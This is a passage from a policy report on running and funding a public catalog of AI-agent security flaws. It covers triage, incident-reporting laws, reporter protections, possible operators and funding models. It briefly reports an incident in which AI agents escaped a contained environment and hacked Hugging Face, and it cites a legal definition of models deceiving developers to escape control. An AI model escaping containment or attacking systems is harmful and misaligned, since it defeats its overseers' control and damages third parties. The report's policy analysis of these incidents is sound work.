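Suppose an analyst spends ten minutes on each report, checking for duplicates and obvious fakes and asking whether the flaw has done real harm or can reach secrets, money or live systems. That takes 150 hours a month. If 40 percent of the reports pass, analyzing them takes 720 hours, and the analysts can finish them all in the month they arrive. The remaining 330 hours are enough to analyze 165 of the other reports. The rest get an ID, a short record and a label marking them as unanalyzed.

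| After one year | No rule | Triage rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reports fully analyzed | 7,200 | 6,300 |
| Reports without full analysis | 3,600 | 4,500 |
| Wait for an urgent report | 6 months | Less than a month |

The triage rule leaves more reports unanalyzed because the first look also takes time, but it is still much better because the analysts choose which reports wait.

A fixed rule for deciding which reports are urgent can also fail when reports surge. If arrivals doubled to 1,800 a month, the first look would take 300 hours and leave time for 450 full analyses, but 720 reports would qualify as urgent. The urgent backlog would then grow by 270 a month. The catalog should set the number of full analyses it has time for and tighten the rule until the urgent reports fit, which here means 25 percent of reports qualify instead of 40 percent. It should publish each change to the rule.

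Some of the reports that analysts set aside will turn out to be serious, and reporters will learn which words get a report to the front of the queue. Analysts can partly correct for this by spending some of the spare hours on a random sample of the low-priority reports. If 3 of 50 turn out to be urgent, the editors can estimate that the rule has misranked about 6% of the low-priority reports.

### What the law already collects

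A voluntary catalog gets reports only from people who want to send them. Researchers often do, but companies embarrassed by their own agents usually don't. Legal duties to report could fill that gap, and several existed by late 2026.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services |
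| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incidents involving the largest models | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | Usually 15 days | National authorities |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Vulnerabilities that attackers are using, and severe security incidents | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report later | National response teams and ENISA |

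PatchPal's leak falls far short of a critical safety incident under SB 53. Such an incident must involve death or injury, harm from a "catastrophic" risk, or a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

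SB 53, California's AI safety law, also didn't cover a much worse case. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI itself then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). In November, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The lawsuit may well put more about the incident on the public record than the reporting law would have.

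Even a report that met the threshold would supply little of what a catalog record needs. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the form to cover the model's version, its permissions or the fix. New York requires the same four items, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. Members of the public can also report incidents in both states.

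The California reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and the public can't get them through records requests. The state may share them with legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, though CalMatters (2025) noted that the copies may be redacted. From January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymized totals. A catalog could use these totals to see how much it was missing, but not to write entries.

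New York's version is faster and may prove more flexible. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final text lets the new office make rules, so it may be able to ask for more detail later. The office will also issue annual reports, according to Government Technology. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to carry out California's SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say the state still needs to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. They treat sorting the reports as one of the state's early design choices.

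The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to how people use them, so a tool that screens job applicants can be high-risk, while a coding agent usually isn't. Reports under the Act go to regulators, not to a public list. Longpre and colleagues say that FLARE-AI doesn't format reports for regulators, so researchers can't use it to meet the Act's requirements.

The Cyber Resilience Act is the most promising source for a catalog. Its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026, and it covers products with digital elements sold in the EU, which would include a coding agent that people install. Suppliers must report active exploitation or a severe effect on the product's security, even if no one has died. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that one form reaches the supplier's national response team, the teams in other countries where the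 product is available, and ENISA. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix. The receiving team can delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances.

ENISA also runs the EU's public vulnerability database, so a reported flaw could become a public entry there once a fix was out. But the exploitation rule wouldn't require PatchPal's supplier to report the researcher's finding, because no attacker had used it. A voluntary catalog misses most of the flaws that companies hide, and the law would also miss most of those that researchers find.

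The two kinds of reporting would work better together if they shared fields. A company could fill in one record with the public fields marked, and the agency could release those fields after a fix or a deadline. SB 53 allows California to let companies follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own reporting rules, if the federal standard is at least about as strict. A federal agency could write such a standard around a fuller record, though California's confidentiality rule would still cover reports that companies send to the state.

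Companies will object that publication makes them less candid. The objection has some merit, especially for near misses, and is a good reason to keep those reports anonymous, but it is a weaker reason to hide a flaw that customers still need to fix.

### Protecting the people who report flaws

The researcher who tested PatchPal may have broken its supplier's terms of use, and perhaps those of the company that runs the model. Either company could close the researcher's account or sue. The usual remedy is a safe harbor, a supplier's promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. The rules might require testers to use their own accounts and fake secrets, to stop if they reach anyone else's data, and to tell the supplier first. Longpre and colleagues call this protection essential.

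A supplier can make this promise only for itself. An agent may combine one company's software with another's model and a third's website, so a researcher would need a promise from all three, and none of them could stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Suppliers also fear that intruders who are caught will claim to be researchers. Clear rules help here too, because an intruder who copied real customer data would have broken them. The catalog could require suppliers to publish a safe harbor before letting them number flaws in their own products.

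California gives employees some legal protection, but it's narrow. SB 53 forbids developers of the largest models to punish a "covered employee" for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. That means only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Amendments removed contractors from the protection, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that such late changes weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

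SB 53 probably wouldn't protect an engineer who reported PatchPal's leak to a public catalog. The leak isn't catastrophic, the engineer may not hold a job the law covers, and the law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a catalog. An older state law protects employees in general when they report violations of law to the authorities, but a security flaw may not break any law.

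SB 53 has features worth copying. It requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and to update them every month on what the company is doing about the report. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. A law for agent flaws could extend these rights to all employees and contractors, and to serious flaws that fall short of a catastrophe.

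Until then, anonymity may be the best protection a catalog can offer reporters. Only 3 of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow it. Allowing anonymous reports will attract fake ones, as MITRE found with SQLite, but an editor can check a report by repeating its 100 trials without knowing who ran them first.

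## Who should run the catalog and pay for it

The organization that runs the catalog has to write to PatchPal's supplier, find a second tester, and keep the wording of the attack secret until January, then publish it even if the supplier objects. That organization, or a successor, should still exist in twenty years, when somebody follows an old link to AGF-2026-0412. Nobody has this job yet, but several organizations could take it on, and most of them would be good at part of it.

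### Six tests for an operator

The troubles of CVE, the NVD and their rivals suggest six tests:

| Test | How to check it | What went wrong elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from suppliers | No supplier can block or edit a record about its own product | Microsoft wrote the thin record of the EternalBlue flaw |
| Stable money | The operator could work for a year after losing its largest funder | CVE came within a day of losing its only one |
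| Cooperation from AI companies | They supply model versions, default permissions and logs | The Agent Incident Registry has "unknown" for access to tools in all 487 records |
| Technical skill | The staff can rerun an attack on an agent | MITRE published SQLite flaws that nobody had reproduced |
| Acceptance outside the United States | Foreign governments and suppliers use the catalog's IDs | Luxembourg's response team started its own numbering system |
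| A handover plan | A named successor has the data and has practiced taking over | The volunteer database OSVDB closed for good in 2016 |

Some of these tests conflict. AI companies will share logs most readily with an organization they trust, and they will probably trust one they help to run, but their involvement would make it less independent. An operator can hire skilled people and gain companies' cooperation later, but independence is harder to add because a company with a seat on the board would have to agree to give it up.

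The handover plan would cost little if the operator made it at the start. The operator would publish a full copy of the public records every day, under a license that lets anyone reuse them. A separate trustee would own the catalog's name and web address, so that a failing operator couldn't hold on to them, as MITRE could with the CVE trademark. The public copy would leave out the withheld attacks, so the successor could hold an encrypted copy of those, with the key divided between two other organizations. Once a year, the successor should run the catalog for a day to find gaps in the plan.

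### CISA's argument against private control

CISA made the fullest case for government control in its September 2025 plan, though it was writing about CVE (CISA, 2025). It starts from the premise that CVE is a public good and that public safety requires government accountability, as it does for cars, aviation, drugs and medical devices. CVE is also a public good in the economist's sense, because one company's use of the list doesn't limit anyone else's, and too few companies will pay for something they can use for free. Governments therefore have a good reason to pay for the list, but they don't have to run it. The comparison with other industries is loose, because regulators can order a recall of cars or medical devices, while CISA can't make a supplier fix its software.

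CISA's next premise is that software companies face a conflict: disclosing a flaw helps their customers but can hurt their sales and reputation. This is true, but the conflict already exists inside CVE, where suppliers write records about their own products under government sponsorship. Suppliers also sit on the board. The attendance list in the CVE Program's minutes for September 2, 2026 has 24 names, at least eight of them under companies that sell software or devices, including Microsoft, Red Hat and Broadcom.

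CISA infers from this that private control would make the catalog less open. Andersen writes more bluntly that private entities prioritize "shareholder value over national security." That would be a strong objection to letting a software company run CVE, but it is a weak one to a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. MITRE, which has run CVE since 1999, is itself a private nonprofit.

CISA also says that other arrangements can lack stability and give donors too much influence. The concern about donors is the best part of its argument, and any foundation would need to address it. The claim about stability is hard to accept from CISA, because its late paperwork nearly let CVE lapse in April 2025 and it stopped helping to fund the NVD shortly before the analysts there stopped work. Governments also have conflicts of interest. The NSA, for example, kept the EternalBlue flaw from Microsoft because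 the flaw was useful to it.

The last premise, that CISA has the mandate, relationships and ability to do the job, is true for American infrastructure. But Andersen's assurance that CISA is accountable to the American people gives a European government little reason to rely on the agency.

So the argument supports strict limits on how much money suppliers can give and how many votes they can hold. It doesn't show that one government should be the only funder, or that the funder should run the catalog.

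### How the candidates compare

These ratings are rough, and "unknown" usually means that the organization doesn't exist yet or hasn't tried.

| Candidate | Independence | Money | AI companies | Skill | Abroad | Handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and MITRE | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| NIST and its AI center | Good | Poor | Fair | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Independent foundation | Fair | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Good | Good |
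| Frontier Model Forum | Poor | Good | Good | Good | Poor | Unknown |
| University response center | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
| Multinational body | Good | Fair | Fair | Unknown | Good | Fair |
| Decentralized system | Fair | Fair | Unknown | Fair | Good | Good |

**CISA and MITRE** could start soonest. OpenAI and Anthropic already number flaws in their own products under CVE's rules, and a second series of IDs for AI flaws could use the same scopes and appeals process. But the program has weak foundations, according to *CVE at a Crossroads* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, 2025), a plan from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The board is supposed to govern CVE, but it has no legal standing and can only recommend changes to MITRE. Full members have no fixed terms, and several have served since 1999. The form that CNAs use most to submit records belongs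 to a volunteer outside the program. CISA doesn't publish CVE's annual budget, so outsiders can't work out what an extension would cost.

In September 2026, the CVE Program's board was also still planning a formal series of penalties for CNAs that break the rules, starting with a notice and retraining and ending with removal, according to the program's minutes. A catalog of agent flaws would need penalties from the start, because its definitions would be easier for suppliers to dispute.

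**NIST** would bring two very different teams: the NVD's analysts and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. CVE submissions grew by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, according to a NIST statement in Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026), and the NVD's analysts fell behind. Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that many leading developers already have voluntary channels with the US government, including CAISI.

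CAISI could therefore be very good at rerunning an attack on the right version of a model. But companies that talk to it voluntarily might stop if it published what they said. Meserole asked for clear rules on when agencies may disclose information that companies volunteer. Having CAISI retest attacks for the catalog would be safer than having it edit the entries.

NIST would also have to listen to the people who use its data. ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026) recommends setting up a permanent advisory council drawn from industry, universities, government and researchers, and publishing figures on the backlog. Any operator could do both at little cost, but a council that only advises would have the same weakness as the CVE board.

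**An independent foundation** could write all six tests into its charter, but it would begin with no money and no track record. According to CyberScoop, the CVE Foundation's treasurer, Pete Allor, said the foundation would soon announce financial backers and could be operating by the end of 2025. In July 2026, CISA was still paying for CVE and MITRE was still running it.

A new foundation might do better inside an existing one, which can supply accountants and lawyers from the first day. The mailing-list message *New work in OpenSSF* sets out a plan for a neutral nonprofit under the Open Source Security Foundation. The nonprofit would expand OSV, a shared database of flaws in open-source software (unrelated to the defunct OSVDB). Several members had pledged "serious funding," and the parent foundation's board had approved the initial plans. The nonprofit would still need rules to keep paying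 members from deciding what it publishes.

**The Frontier Model Forum** has the closest access to the companies. Its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have all agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Meserole would rather strengthen channels like this one than start new institutions, because trusted relationships work faster. That is probably right for urgent warnings among the six members.

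But the agreement is private, so a company that uses PatchPal, or a volunteer who writes a plugin for it, couldn't look up the flaw. The forum also has the tax status of a business league, which exists to serve its members' common interests, and running the catalog would require it to judge those members' products. Its members don't include Chinese developers or most companies that build agents on other people's models. The forum would be a valuable contributor to a catalog run by someone else.

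**A university response center**, CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon, already takes reports about any supplier's product and coordinates fixes among several suppliers, as a flaw like PatchPal's requires. Its parent institute has also partnered with the White House on VINCE, a system for collecting and distributing reports of vulnerabilities that AI has found, according to CyberScoop's *NIST wants to overhaul its vulnerability database for the AI age*. That experience is useful, but the volume of ordinary software flaws could leave the staff little time for agents. The Defense Department also sponsors the parent institute, so the catalog could again depend on federal contracts.

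**A multinational body** would be the easiest for other countries to accept. It wouldn't have to create a separate set of names, since CyberScoop reports that NATO's cyber defense arm can now issue CVE IDs through ENISA. Technology companies also see the need for such a body. Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Strengthening the CVE Program*, which strongly supports CVE, says the program relies heavily on American oversight and money.

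Membership is the difficult question. If China stays out, its developers, whose models are used around the world, have less reason to cooperate. If it joins, other members will worry about sharing unfixed flaws with its government, and China might reasonably worry about sharing them with the NSA. One solution is for governments to fund the catalog and vote on general rules, but see an unfixed flaw no earlier than anyone else unless it affects their own systems. Even this could take years to agree on.

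**A decentralized system** would need no agreement on who is in charge, though even GCVE, which works this way, has some central parts. The Luxembourg response team CIRCL hosts and operates GCVE's database, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Welcome Global Cybersecurity Vulnerability Enumeration Launch*, and a board of regular contributors helps set GCVE's technical direction.

Critics of decentralization prefer a single set of names. Haiman Wong of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argues in Dark Reading's *Europe’s GCVE Raises Concerns Over Fragmentation in Vulnerability Databases* that security tends to benefit more from harmonized, coordinated sources. Leiserson and colleagues add that decentralization makes it harder to remove duplicates and settle disputes, and duplicates are already harder to spot among agent flaws. Many organizations could number flaws in particular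 products, but someone would still have to edit the list of patterns.

### One global list, many national services

Leiserson and colleagues propose a compromise between one catalog and many. A Global Vulnerability Catalog would assign IDs and maintain records with enough information for people to act on. National or regional programs would do most of the other work, such as helping local suppliers with disclosure, tracking attacks in their region, translating advisories and advising particular industries. The EU, Japanese and South Korean databases already build on CVE in roughly this way.

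The EternalBlue flaw shows how the two levels would fit together without repeating each other's work. The global catalog would have assigned the ID, and it would probably have rejected "Remote Code Execution" as the cause, because that field would accept only entries in a set format. A British program could then have warned hospitals that attackers were using the flaw.

A new legal entity would run the catalog, and its board would control the budget and oversee the managers. Software suppliers, users, toolmakers, researchers and other governments would have a say through either board seats or an advisory council. The board would have a fixed size and fixed terms. It would publish annual reports and allow independent audits. The new entity would keep every CVE record and the existing CNAs, and take over the US contract as smoothly as possible. Leiserson and colleagues prefer a long transition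 to a quick one that might interrupt the numbering.

The plan would leave NIST's analysts with much less to do, because the catalog would require suppliers to provide product names, affected versions and the mistakes they made before it accepted a record. Suppliers know these details better than a government contractor does. In October 2026, Leiserson and colleagues proposed four structural changes in a joint reply to NIST from their institute and the Software Safety Institute. They argued that AI-driven threats are outpacing the traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities.

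One objection is that a form can check a record's format but not its accuracy, so a supplier could enter a severity score that is too low. Leiserson and colleagues reply that anyone could spot a pattern of low scores in public data, and that the damage to the supplier's reputation would outweigh the benefit. They also find little evidence that the NVD's additions are more accurate than what suppliers could provide. But they concede that regulations and contracts may give suppliers a reason to understate severity, since a high-risk flaw can bring extra duties. Understated scores would be harder to spot in a catalog for agents, because severity depends on default permissions that outsiders often don't know.

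The politics are also difficult. The United States would have to give up some control in return for sharing the cost, but CISA wants a larger role, and the proposed CVE amendment would have given CISA one. Leiserson and colleagues want seats for governments committed to stability in cyberspace, but governments will disagree about which of them qualify.

The new catalog might also exclude AI flaws such as jailbreaks, even if its board took over all of CVE's records. Leiserson and colleagues leave open whether a model's failure should get an ID when the cause is insufficient training rather than a coding error.

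Splitting the work between a global catalog and national programs would suit agents if the catalog accepted records of their flaws. The global record for PatchPal would list the product, the conditions and the test results, which are the same everywhere. A national program could tell companies which reporting laws apply and which local industries use the agent.

### What NASA does for pilots

In aviation's reporting system, one agency pays and another receives the reports. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly escaped after making the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report hazards and mistakes, but many hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend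 their licenses. Since 1976 the FAA has paid for the system and NASA, which can't punish pilots, has run it.

A report goes through a few steps:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened and puts their name on a detachable strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call with questions.
3. They send the strip back as proof that the person reported, and remove identifying details from the rest.
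4. They alert people who can fix an urgent hazard, and add many of the reports to a public database.

The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish anyone, except when they concern accidents or crimes. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days and meets other conditions.

An operator for AI near misses could copy most of aviation's near-miss reporting system. An engineer whose agent almost deleted a customer's files could then report it to someone with no power to fine the company. Near-miss reporting works in aviation because the regulator doesn't handle the reports, even though aviation safety as a whole requires government accountability, as CISA notes.

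NASA can remove an airline's name from a report and still teach other pilots something, but the catalog has to name products. A record of PatchPal's flaw is of little use to customers if it doesn't say "PatchPal." Secrecy is also a bigger problem for agents, because a working prompt can help a stranger steal a key, while a report about a confusing chart doesn't help anyone attack an airplane.

A promise of leniency would also protect AI companies less than it protects pilots. The FAA regulates American pilots and can waive its own penalties, but no single agency can promise an AI company that state attorneys general, European regulators and its own customers won't take action against it. To report a mistake, an engineer may also need logs that belong to an employer, whereas a pilot can describe one from memory.

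The FAA has funded NASA's reporting system for about fifty years, so a single government funder can last. The FAA may have kept paying because it needs the reports for its own work. An agency required to regulate AI agents might keep funding a catalog for the same reason.

### Four ways to pay

Suppose the catalog costs $4 million a year. That might cover 14 people at $200,000 each, $400,000 for retesting and $800,000 for computers, security and audits. The money could come from four kinds of source:

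| Source | What it would take | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | $4 million in one government's budget | Legislators cut it, or an official signs the contract late |
| Membership fees | 40 members paying $100,000 each | A few large members threaten to leave over a record |
| Levy | 1 cent per $100 on $40 billion of sales | Suppliers persuade a court or legislature to end it |
| Endowment | $100 million, spending 4 percent a year | Markets fall, or the work outgrows the fund |

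An appropriation is the natural way to pay for something everyone can use, but few voters will notice if it shrinks. Just Security describes the NVD as infrastructure that doesn't make headlines and argues that the United States is underinvesting in it. Money can also arrive late after Congress approves it. Leiserson and colleagues cite press reports that contracts across the Department of Homeland Security were delayed in 2025 while its new secretary changed priorities.

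Membership fees have a free-rider problem because a supplier that pays also helps competitors that don't. Leiserson and colleagues point out that it would be worse if paying gave a supplier an advantage, since that advantage would probably be kinder treatment in the catalog. Companies that only use the data are safer donors because they want it to be accurate, but they may not renew their funding every year. The plan allows industry money if it isn't too concentrated among a few donors and has no connection to decisions about the catalog.

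Governments could also pay membership dues. Leiserson and colleagues suggest tying dues to board seats or to each country's share of the catalog's entries. Tying them to entries could reward secrecy, because a country whose suppliers report their flaws would pay more than one whose suppliers hide them. Basing dues on the size of each country's economy would avoid this.

A levy would make all the suppliers it covers contribute. It should be based on sales, because a charge per flaw would penalize suppliers for reporting flaws. But it would need a law that defines an AI agent well enough that companies couldn't avoid the charge by calling their product something else. One country's levy would pay for a service that the whole world uses, unless other countries joined. The EU could at least charge American companies for what they sell in Europe.

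Angry donors can't take back money they gave to an endowment. But the work may grow faster than the endowment does. If reports doubled and the budget rose to $8 million, the fund would need $200 million. A 25 percent fall in the markets would cut the $4 million payout to $3 million. An endowment might be better for keeping old records online than for paying analysts. If keeping them online cost $300,000 a year, $7.5 million would be enough, and the catalog's links would keep working even if the rest of its funding ran out.

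A mixture of funding sources would be safer than any single one. If no funder gave more than 30 percent of the budget, losing the largest would leave a gap of at most $1.2 million a year. A $4 million reserve would cover that gap for more than three years, but it would cover the loss of a sole funder for only one year. AI companies could reasonably pay for the reserve in a single gift, before the catalog has published anything about them.
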